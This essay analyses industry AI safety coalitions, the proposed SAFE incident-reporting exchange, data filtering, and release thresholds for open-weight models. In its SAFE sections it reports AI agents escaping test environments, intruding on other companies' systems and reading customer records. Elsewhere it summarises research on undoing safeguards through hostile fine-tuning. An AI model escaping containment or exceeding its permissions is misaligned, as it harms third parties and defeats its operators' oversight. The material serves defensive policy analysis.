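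The security alliance also had a political purpose. The Trump administration was considering restrictions on models like GLM 5.2, and Nvidia argued in its launch statement that blanket restrictions on advanced open models would weaken defenders. Nvidia has a commercial reason for this view, because organisations need chips to run open models themselves.

The security alliance had more than 120 members by 4 August, according to Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. Nvidia listed 122 in late October, so almost all of the growth came in the first eight days. Nvidia describes every member on that list as an "inaugural" partner, including Amazon and Visa, which joined on 4 August. Mistral, the French developer of open-weight models, may also have joined after the launch. It is missing from a shorter list in Sutherland (2026), *Organizations Pledge Cooperation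 in Open Secure AI Alliance*.

Besides Mistral, the October list includes three American developers of open-weight models: Reflection AI, Thinking Machines Lab and Nous Research. Nvidia also publishes open-weight models, and SpaceXAI, another partner, plans to release the weights of its Grok models. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are not on the list. Hugging Face could use Z.ai's GLM 5.2, Nvidia's main example of why defenders need open models, without Z.ai joining anything, because the weights were already public.

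Nvidia's two announcements list contributions from 23 of the 122 partners. Nvidia presented these as a selection, so the true number of contributors is probably higher. Mistral contributed Shieldstral, an open-weight model that checks content for safety problems. The announcements list nothing from Reflection AI, Thinking Machines Lab or Nous Research. Some of the tools are older than the security alliance. For example, in 2023 Amazon published Cedar, a language for writing rules about what a program may do. Its inclusion is good evidence that Amazon shares security tools, but not that the alliance led Amazon to build one.

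### The three laboratories that stayed out

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not join. Muncaster wrote at the launch that their reasons were unclear, but The Stack reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company declined because it was concerned that people could use open-weight models as weapons. He wanted mandatory safety testing for all AI models.

All three companies helped to found Akrites, so they don't object to shared security work in general. Google also has an indirect link to the security alliance, because in 2025 it agreed to buy Wiz, a security company that is one of the alliance's partners.

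Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at the software company Exabeam, told Muncaster the developers of the leading models needed to take part. He also wanted the industry to agree on who is liable when an AI agent does more than its operator allowed. Gene Moody of the software company Action1 doubted the effort would achieve much, because anyone who runs a model on their own hardware can remove its safety controls or retrain it.

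Moody is right about safeguards inside a model, but many of the security alliance's tools protect the systems an agent tries to reach. If a bank's server refuses requests from unknown programs, it doesn't matter whether an attacker has retrained the model that sends them. These tools can't stop someone from using an altered model against a less careful organisation, which is closer to Amodei's concern.

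On 2 September, about five weeks after the launch, Nvidia handed the security alliance to the Linux Foundation. IBM had taken a little over two years to do the same with Eclipse, a product that other companies had already built on, whereas Nvidia handed over a new coalition with a draft proposal and a collection of tools, many of which members had developed separately. The transfer was a small step for the Linux Foundation too. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* reports that the foundation had been a partner from the start, with the role of providing neutral ground for competitors. The foundation published its formal announcement on 14 September (Linux Foundation (2026)), and new members now apply through its enrolment system.

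A neutral host can reassure companies that worry about Nvidia's influence. It does little to address Anthropic's stated objection, which was to the risks of open-weight models and would apply whoever ran the coalition. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were still not on the partner list in late October.

### How the Shared AI Findings Exchange would work

The security alliance's main proposal so far is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), through which companies would report failures in their AI systems and learn from one another's. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members wrote the first draft. The Linux Foundation opened it for public comment on 4 August with *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026).

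According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would have to report an incident if an AI system:

- entered or exploited another organisation's system without permission;
- breached confidential information; or
- kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that it had no permission to do so.

They would also report certain near misses. A company couldn't avoid reporting by saying it meant no harm, because under the draft "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." The same applies if the company or its agent believed the target was only a simulation.

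Suppose a company discovers on Monday 2 November that an agent it was testing has read customer records at another firm. It would have to tell that firm as soon as possible. Cybersecurity Dive reports that companies must notify customers of a credible data exposure within 72 hours, in this case by Thursday. The company would send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days, by Friday. If the deadlines run from the discovery, it would publish a preliminary account by 2 December, unless security, legal or investigative reasons prevented it, and report on repairs by 31 January.

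Meanwhile, the company would keep the evidence, including the agent's instructions and permissions, a record of each tool it used, and the versions of the model and its safeguards. Reviewers would look beyond the model and might find that the agent got out through a network connection that a cloud provider had left open and the testers believed was closed. SAFE could then recommend that test systems block all outside connections by default, and publish a test that other companies could run on their own systems.

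The drafters took the idea from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports about safety problems in flight. Justin Boitano of Nvidia compared an agent's harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and carries out its actions, to an aircraft's flight recorder. Pilots have an incentive to use the aviation system, because those who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty from the US aviation regulator. But Axios reports that SAFE has no formal safe harbour, so a company that reported an incident could still face legal action over it.

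Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been very little pushback and that companies wanted to share. That may be true of the companies he has spoken to, but agreeing with a draft is easy. A better test will be whether a member shares an incident that nobody else knows about.

SAFE would also start without the companies whose incidents prompted it. Cybersecurity Dive notes that models from both OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their test environments and hacked other companies, and neither developer belongs to the security alliance. Hugging Face, one of the victims, helped write the draft. A victim can describe what an intruder did on its servers, but the company that ran the agent usually has the best record of why it happened.

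The developer of an open-weight model may never hear about an incident involving it. For example, if a hospital downloads a Mistral model and runs it as an agent in its own data centre, and the agent enters a supplier's computers, the hospital has the logs. SAFE's proposed membership therefore usefully includes organisations that use AI, as well as developers, cloud providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure. If only developers joined, the exchange would probably miss many such incidents.

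Government agencies could take part in SAFE as observers without control, and it would operate independently of any single company. In early September, however, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still presented SAFE as a request for comments. Mistral and the other partners have joined a coalition that proposes to share incidents, but joining does not in itself commit them to sharing their own.

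### Meta and the Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit, in 2023 to work on the safety of the most advanced models. Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024. To join, they had to show that they were building or using such models and had a record of including safeguards in their development.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, as it stood in June 2025, lists the conditions in more detail. A member must help fund the Forum's safety work for at least three years and take part in its workshops. It must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks and publish guidelines for dealing with those risks. It must also have a safety review process that could delay or suspend a model's release.

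The last condition is a fairly weak limit on release. Meta must have a review that could block a model, but the conditions don't specify how dangerous a model must be to be blocked, and they leave the decision to Meta.

In June 2025, Meta was the only member of the Frontier Model Forum known mainly for open-weight models, a description that became less accurate when it released the closed model Muse Spark in 2026. The Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) lists Polina Zvyagina as a Meta representative. If the three-year minimum applied when Meta joined, its financial commitment lasts until May 2027.

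The Frontier Model Forum also has an agreement for sharing information about threats and vulnerabilities in frontier AI. It announced the agreement in March 2025 and published a progress update in February 2026. Meta was a member throughout 2025, but membership alone doesn't show how much it has shared.

### Two European codes

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter covers how developers assess and manage severe risks. It applies only to the most advanced models, so a company can sign the whole code without yet having a model that the chapter covers.

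Kroet (2025) reported in August that Mistral was among the first 26 or so companies to sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Meta had already refused, arguing that the code restricted innovation. Developers that don't sign must still show in some other way that they comply with the law. In September 2026, the European Commission listed 22 signatories, including xAI, which had signed only the safety chapter (*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The list still included Mistral, but not Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai.

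Meta did sign a different EU code, on labelling AI-generated content, and so did Mistral. Meta evidently does not object to every voluntary code in Europe, and labelling a picture as AI-generated is a much smaller concession than accepting rules about when a model is safe enough to release. The European Commission's list of the labelling code's 266 signatories, updated on 18 November 2026, includes none of the four Chinese developers.

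The table sets out these memberships and commitments by type, with the date of each entry.

| Developer | Dues: Frontier Model Forum | Tools: Open Secure AI Alliance | Incidents: the Forum's sharing agreement | Release: EU code for general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Joined May 2024 | Not a partner, October 2026 | Forum member at its announcement, March 2025 | Refused, by August 2025 |
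| Mistral | Not a member, June 2025 | Contributed Shieldstral, August 2026 | Not a Forum member, June 2025 | Signed, by August 2025 |
| Reflection AI, Thinking Machines Lab, Nous Research | Not members, June 2025 | Partners, October 2026; no contribution named, August 2026 | Not Forum members, June 2025 | Not listed, September 2026 |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai | Not members, June 2025 | Not partners, October 2026 | Not Forum members, June 2025 | Not listed, September 2026 |

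Some Chinese developers have made safety commitments that the last row doesn't show. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, was one of 16 companies that agreed to set thresholds for severe risks and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. Meta and Mistral made the same promise. On paper, it limits releases more strictly than the Forum's requirement to have a review process. In December 2024, DeepSeek was among 17 Chinese companies that signed safety commitments through an industry alliance in China.

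The table also leaves out MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, and ROOST, a nonprofit that develops open-source tools for online safety. Any of these developers could be active in either.

### What membership lists leave out

A company can be absent from a membership list for several reasons, and the list doesn't show which one applies. Meta publicly refused to sign the EU code. Moonshot, which is absent from the Frontier Model Forum, may have never applied, been turned down, or been unwilling to meet one of the conditions. Political tension between the United States and China might also have discouraged both Moonshot and the Forum. These explanations have very different implications for anyone hoping to recruit Moonshot.

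A company's presence on a list is also hard to interpret. Mistral might have released its safety model, Shieldstral, without the security alliance, since customers who run its other models may need one. Learning whether membership changed anything would require comparing what companies did before and after joining with what similar companies did outside. Yue and Nagle could make such a comparison for PyTorch because its code records every contribution. There is no comparable record of unreported incidents or of models that a company decided not to release.

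Membership lists also leave out safety work that a company does alone. According to The Next Web, Moonshot tried to limit misuse of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model launched in October 2026, by removing material about cyberattacks from its training. This changed what the company released, so it is more like a limit on release than like paying dues or contributing a tool.

Removing material from an open-weight model's training data is harder to undo than adding a filter that runs alongside the model. Anyone who downloads the weights can easily leave out the filter, but restoring the missing knowledge requires further training. Moody's objection still applies, because a skilled attacker can do that training. The removal may also make the model less useful to defenders, who need to understand attacks to investigate them, as Hugging Face did with GLM 5.2.

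## Whether the foundation model carries over to AI safety work

Moonshot filtered its training data on its own. If it published the filter, other developers could use it too, and they could share the cost of keeping it up to date. The case for doing AI safety work through a foundation rests on five premises:

1. Some safety work doesn't make one company's product more attractive than another's.
2. A company that contributes gets something that non-contributors don't.
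3. Neutral control removes the fear that a rival will steer the work to suit itself.
4. Publishing safety work costs open-weight developers less than closed ones, because they already give away their models.
5. The safety that people want from developers consists of things that someone can build and share.

The last premise is the most doubtful. Developers can share a filter, but it is harder to see how they could jointly decide not to release a model.

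### A test suite and a delay

Suppose two labs could each write half of a suite of safety tests. Each half costs 5 to write and is worth 6 to the lab that writes it, because it suits that lab's own models, and 4 to the other lab.

Suppose each lab has a model that could help attackers, and the lab could delay the release until defenders have prepared. A delay costs the lab 5 in lost business, and the added safety is worth 4 to each lab.

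| Who takes part | Net gain from the test suite | Net gain from the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Both labs | 5 each | 3 each |
| One lab | 1 for that lab, 4 for the other | −1 for that lab, 4 for the other |
| Neither | 0 each | 0 each |

Contributing to the test suite raises a lab's payoff by 1 whatever the other lab does, so neither is tempted to free ride as the three firms in the earlier example were. Delaying lowers a lab's payoff by 1 whatever the other does, so neither lab delays, although each would net 3 instead of 0 if both delayed.

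A foundation suits the test suite well. The labs already want to contribute, so they mainly need an open licence, somewhere to keep the code and some assurance that neither lab will take it over. A foundation can help even when the incentive is weaker. If each half were worth only 4 to each lab, neither lab would write one, but a foundation could collect 5 in dues from each and hire engineers to do the work. Each lab would gain 3 overall, and benefits such as board votes would give them a reason to pay.

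Nobody can hire a contractor to delay a lab's release. To make delaying worthwhile, someone would have to impose a penalty of more than 1 on a lab that broke the agreement. If inspectors caught half of the breaches, the penalty would have to exceed 2, and if they caught one in ten, it would have to exceed 10. A foundation has no inspectors with access to unreleased models, and its penalties are weak because the open licence lets an expelled member keep using everything the foundation has published. An agreement among competitors to hold back products might also break competition law.

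Labs that expect to deal with each other repeatedly could enforce a delay themselves. A lab that breaks the agreement gains 1 immediately but loses 3 in every later round if the other lab stops cooperating. This works only if each lab can tell whether the other has cheated. Release dates are public, but the test results that should have led to a delay often aren't. Retaliation also comes too late to undo the harm once people have downloaded the weights.

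Most real safety tasks fall between these two cases.

| Task | What labs can share | What each lab must do itself | Closer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Questions, scoring code, methods of attack | Act on a bad result | Test suite |
| Data filtering | Lists of terms, classifiers | Accept a model that may be weaker in related subjects | Test suite, if the filter does little damage |
| Safeguards that survive fine-tuning | Training methods, results of attacks | Use them in its own models | Test suite, if a fund pays for the research |
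| Incident reports | A common format, a database | Admit its failures | Delay |
| Release thresholds | The wording of the threshold | Hold back a product | Delay |

### Testing what an attacker could make of a model

Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, meaning train it further on new data, so its developer has to test more than the version it plans to release. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how they simulated an attacker with technical experts and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests until it refused almost none. They also trained it to research biology with a web browser and to solve hacking exercises.

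The modified gpt-oss model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss didn't reach that level either.

Other labs can use this method. In July 2026 Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, its first open-weight model. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes fine-tuning versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests, and credits OpenAI with the framework. The company also gave four outside organisations early access. It found that Inkling was no more dangerous than open-weight models that people could already download.

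A shared suite would make such comparisons fairer. OpenAI didn't fine-tune its competitors' models the way it fine-tuned its own, so its results probably understate what an attacker could do with them. But test questions are easier to share than fine-tuning attacks. For their attacks, Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's internal training software, which the company would have commercial reasons to keep private.

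Few developers seem to run these tests so far. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families of 2025, each from a different organisation. Only OpenAI reported testing its model against hostile fine-tuning, though some of the others may have done so without reporting it.

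The premise that safety work doesn't set products apart holds better for biology than for cybersecurity. Few customers choose a chatbot for its knowledge of pathogens, but many want one that is good at finding flaws in software. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM 5.2, scored 84.5 on CyberGym, a test of that ability. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai's own table puts it just ahead of the closed models Fable 5 (83.8) and GPT-5.6 Sol (83.6). Such a score is evidence of a security risk, but it is also a selling point. Thinking Machines observes that developers often treat such results as benchmarks to optimise, so a lab might hesitate to share a hacking test that would help rivals improve their products.

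Labs might also distrust a test suite that a rival controls. The rival could choose tests that its own models pass, or train on the questions before anyone else saw them. A foundation could put a committee from several labs in charge of the suite and keep some questions secret, although it then couldn't publish those questions. But neutral control can't settle a disagreement about aims, such as the one that kept Anthropic out of the Open Secure AI Alliance.

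### Filtering the training data

Fine-tuning can easily undo a model's refusals because the model still has the knowledge it was refusing to share. Filtering the training data is meant to stop the model from acquiring that knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this with weapons-related biology, training models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

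A program first searched every document for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen". Documents with at least two such terms went to a classifier, a small model trained on expert-labelled examples, which decided which to remove. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training. In a stricter version, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist caught, about 8 per cent of those in the main training stage.

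The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one in other subjects. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. But they could still use dangerous information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues reduced this problem by adding a safeguard after training, but combining fine-tuning with dangerous information in the prompt defeated every defence they tried.

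A weaker filter may do little. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology-related sources in gpt-oss's training data, and Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect on the model's biology scores.

Later studies have improved on filtering whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was only as capable in medicine as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Filtering whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the compute.

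In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further by following every 50 ordinary training steps with one that made the model worse at predicting medical text. At about 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to bring the model up to the level of an unfiltered one, compared with 0.10 million after document filtering alone. The advantage was about 20-fold at this size but only threefold for their smallest model, so the method might work even better in larger models.

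These barriers look much lower when measured in dollars. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that an attacker with suitable data could reverse O'Brien and colleagues' safeguard for less than $100. They also trained protein models with up to 3 billion parameters on data without viral proteins, and fine-tuning restored the lost performance for about $80 at most. For Glarou and Jaggi's model, a single Nvidia H100 chip could probably process 2.09 million tokens in under a minute.

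Filtering costs the defender more than undoing it costs the attacker. O'Brien and colleagues' filtering run occupied 80 H100s for about a day and a half, which would cost roughly $11,500 at the $4 per GPU-hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume. Only one attacker has to pay to undo it because, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone else to download. The attacker's main difficulty may be finding the right data, but Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much of an obstacle that is.

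All of these models are far smaller than Inkling, which has 975 billion parameters. In Maiwald and colleagues' study, undoing the filter took more resources for larger models, so it may take far more for the largest ones, but none of these studies tested that. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there is a key gap in the evidence on how well such safeguards work in the real world.

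Filters for training data are well suited to public release. O'Brien and colleagues released their code, data and models without a foundation. A foundation would be more useful for the routine work that follows, such as extending the blocklist to other languages and correcting a classifier that removes harmless documents. Each lab that helped would get a filter better suited to its own data, which would give it a private reason to contribute.

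A foundation can't make a lab use the filter, though. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest models, every method they tried hurt the models' abilities in biology more than in general subjects. A lab with customers in biotechnology might lose them to a competitor that didn't filter. If the lab loses more this way than it gains from being safer, filtering has the same problem as the delay, even though the filter itself is free.

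### Safeguards added after training

Other methods are meant to make a finished model resist fine-tuning, but they have a poor record so far. Casper and colleagues found that the inventors of such methods often report resistance to thousands of hostile examples or more, but other researchers have usually undone the safeguards within several hundred fine-tuning steps. None of the ten technical reports mentioned such training.

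One likely reason is free riding, since a lab would pay the whole cost of research that may well fail. Casper and colleagues describe companies' incentives to develop robust safeguards as "currently limited". *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which proposes a tiered approach to releasing weights, argues that developers should accept this work as part of being open. But such an appeal doesn't change what the work costs or who benefits from it.

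A foundation could change that by paying for the research out of dues, as Alpha-Omega does for security repairs. It would also be well placed to pay for independent attacks on each new method, since inventors' own tests have proved too optimistic. Some open-weight models might still enable serious misuse even with safeguards, though, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

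### What open-weight developers keep private

A developer that gives away its model seems to have little to lose by publishing its safety work too. Outsiders can also check that work more easily, because they can test the model on their own computers.

Developers that release a model's weights often don't share other information about it. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that Inkling's model card was much shorter than he expected from American labs, and that the documentation of its training data contained "almost nothing of interest". Of the ten reports that Casper and colleagues read, six mentioned selecting training data for safety, two of them in three sentences or fewer. Once a model's weights are public, its data and training methods may be the main things that rivals can't copy. A developer could publish a general-purpose filter without revealing its data, but explaining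 exactly what the filter removed would reveal more.

Closed developers also publish useful safety research. Wallace and colleagues worked at OpenAI, and Rathi is at Anthropic. The other filtering studies came mostly from universities, the nonprofit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. This evidence doesn't really support the premise that open-weight developers lose less by publishing, but it suggests that a shared body could draw on both open-weight and closed developers.

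### Incident reports and release thresholds

Filing an incident report mostly benefits other labs. Suppose a report has a downside of 5 units and a benefit of 1 for the lab that files it, and a benefit of 4 for each of ten other labs. Together the labs would gain a net 36, but the lab that filed would lose 4. A foundation can reduce the downside by keeping reports confidential, as the Shared AI Findings Exchange would at first. The foundation would still struggle to detect a member that reported nothing.

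Release thresholds require the most restraint, and a mistaken release of open weights cannot be undone. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company withdrew an update to its closed model GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have withdrawn its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

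Tse and colleagues, from Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI, therefore recommend stricter thresholds for open weights. Under their framework, a developer judges a model by what a well-resourced attacker could make it do. The developer can publish the weights if the model is in the green zone, should limit access or widen it in stages if the model is in the yellow zone, and should suspend the release if it is in the red zone. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, the developer can only help others defend themselves.

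Z.ai has already delayed a release on its own. It unveiled GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but withheld the weights because the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned. KIberblick reports that Z.ai missed its announced date and published the weights on 28 August. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a Concordia researcher who believed that no Chinese lab had previously given safety as a public reason for such a delay. Concordia later wrote the framework with Z.ai, so it isn't a disinterested source.

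The delay was short and may have done Z.ai little harm. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.ai let selected security partners test the model first, then offered wider access through its own service before publishing the weights. In the two-lab example, a lab values the added safety at 4, so it would delay without any agreement if staged access reduced its loss from delaying to 3, down from 5. A foundation could shorten each stage by recruiting and vetting defenders in advance.

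A bigger problem is that labs measure their models against one another's. OpenAI and Thinking Machines both justified their releases partly by showing that comparable open-weight models already existed. That is reasonable for a single release, since withholding a model protects nobody if attackers can download an equally dangerous one. But if five labs in turn each release a model that scores 2 points higher than the last on a test of dangerous ability, the best open model ends up 10 points higher, even though no single release added more than 2. Tse and colleagues warn about this cumulative risk and recommend reviewing it periodically.

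The same reasoning offers some hope for an agreement. Suppose a delay adds safety only if both labs take part, and the added safety is worth 8 to each. Each lab still nets 3 if both delay. A lab that releases early now gets 0 instead of 4, so it prefers to delay as long as it trusts the other to do so. The labs would then need reassurance more than penalties, and a forum where they showed each other their test results might be enough. With ten labs in several countries, though, a single release could make everyone else's delay pointless.

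A foundation does have one penalty that could matter, which is withdrawing the right to use its trademark. It could own a label that developers may use to advertise a model as tested only if they followed an agreed threshold. If business customers insisted on the label, a lab might lose more by forfeiting it than it would gain by breaking the agreement. The penalty would not influence a developer without such customers, and the weights would already be public by the time the foundation withdrew the label. Governments can demand inspections and impose fines before a release, so they are better suited to enforcing a threshold that a foundation helped to write.

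### Objections to a shared safety body

Companies might join a foundation for the reputation and do little work. Casper and colleagues warn researchers about "safety washing", and the Open Secure AI Alliance's announcements listed no contribution from most of its partners. A foundation could require work as well as dues, as the x402 Foundation does for its top tier, and publish who contributed what. This is practical for code and tests, which leave a public record. It is much harder to check whether a member has quietly held back a dangerous model, so a foundation that gave credit for restraint would have to rely largely on members' own accounts.

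Critics might also object to a safety body that lobbies against regulation. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) promoted Nvidia's new tool for testing AI agents and advised policymakers against "sweeping restrictions on open methods". The week before, the foundation and companies including IBM, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia had signed an open letter calling on governments to encourage open models. The AI Alliance also combines technical work with advocacy.

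The sponsors' views on the law don't affect how well the tools work, and the advice may be right. The conflict of interest is more serious for evaluations. A body that campaigns against restrictions has a reason not to pay for a test that could show an open model is too dangerous to release. It could reduce the problem by giving control of the tests and their results to people who don't answer to the board that directs its advocacy.

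Some safety findings would help attackers if a foundation published them. Wallace and colleagues described their method only in general terms and didn't release the modified models. O'Brien and colleagues could publish more because they worked with related but less dangerous knowledge, though part of their data is available only to researchers who register.

Foundations already keep software flaws secret until a fix is ready, but this practice works less well for open-weight models. Once users have installed a software fix, the details of the flaw are much less dangerous. A developer can publish a safer version of a model, but an attacker can keep using the old one, so a finding about how to misuse it may stay dangerous for years. A shared body would probably have to publish its tools but restrict some of its results to vetted researchers, so outsiders would have to take its conclusions partly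 on trust.

Finally, closed labs might write rules that open-weight developers can't follow. A rule that every developer must monitor its users, block harmful requests and be able to withdraw a model would suit a company that runs its models on its own computers, but no open-weight developer could comply. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restrictions on open weights don't address the underlying weakness, because fine-tuning has also removed safeguards from closed models that customers were allowed to fine-tune.

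That is a good reason to test closed models for the same weakness, but it doesn't make the risks equal. Thinking Machines, which offers fine-tuning as a service, points out that a provider can monitor its customers and cut them off. A fairer rule would specify a result and let developers choose the method. For example, it could require that a model give no significant help with a biological weapon even after an attacker has spent $100,000 on fine-tuning it. Developers of open and closed models could both try to meet that standard. The rule might still prevent the release of the most capable models' weights, and a company whose business depends on releasing them could leave the foundation.
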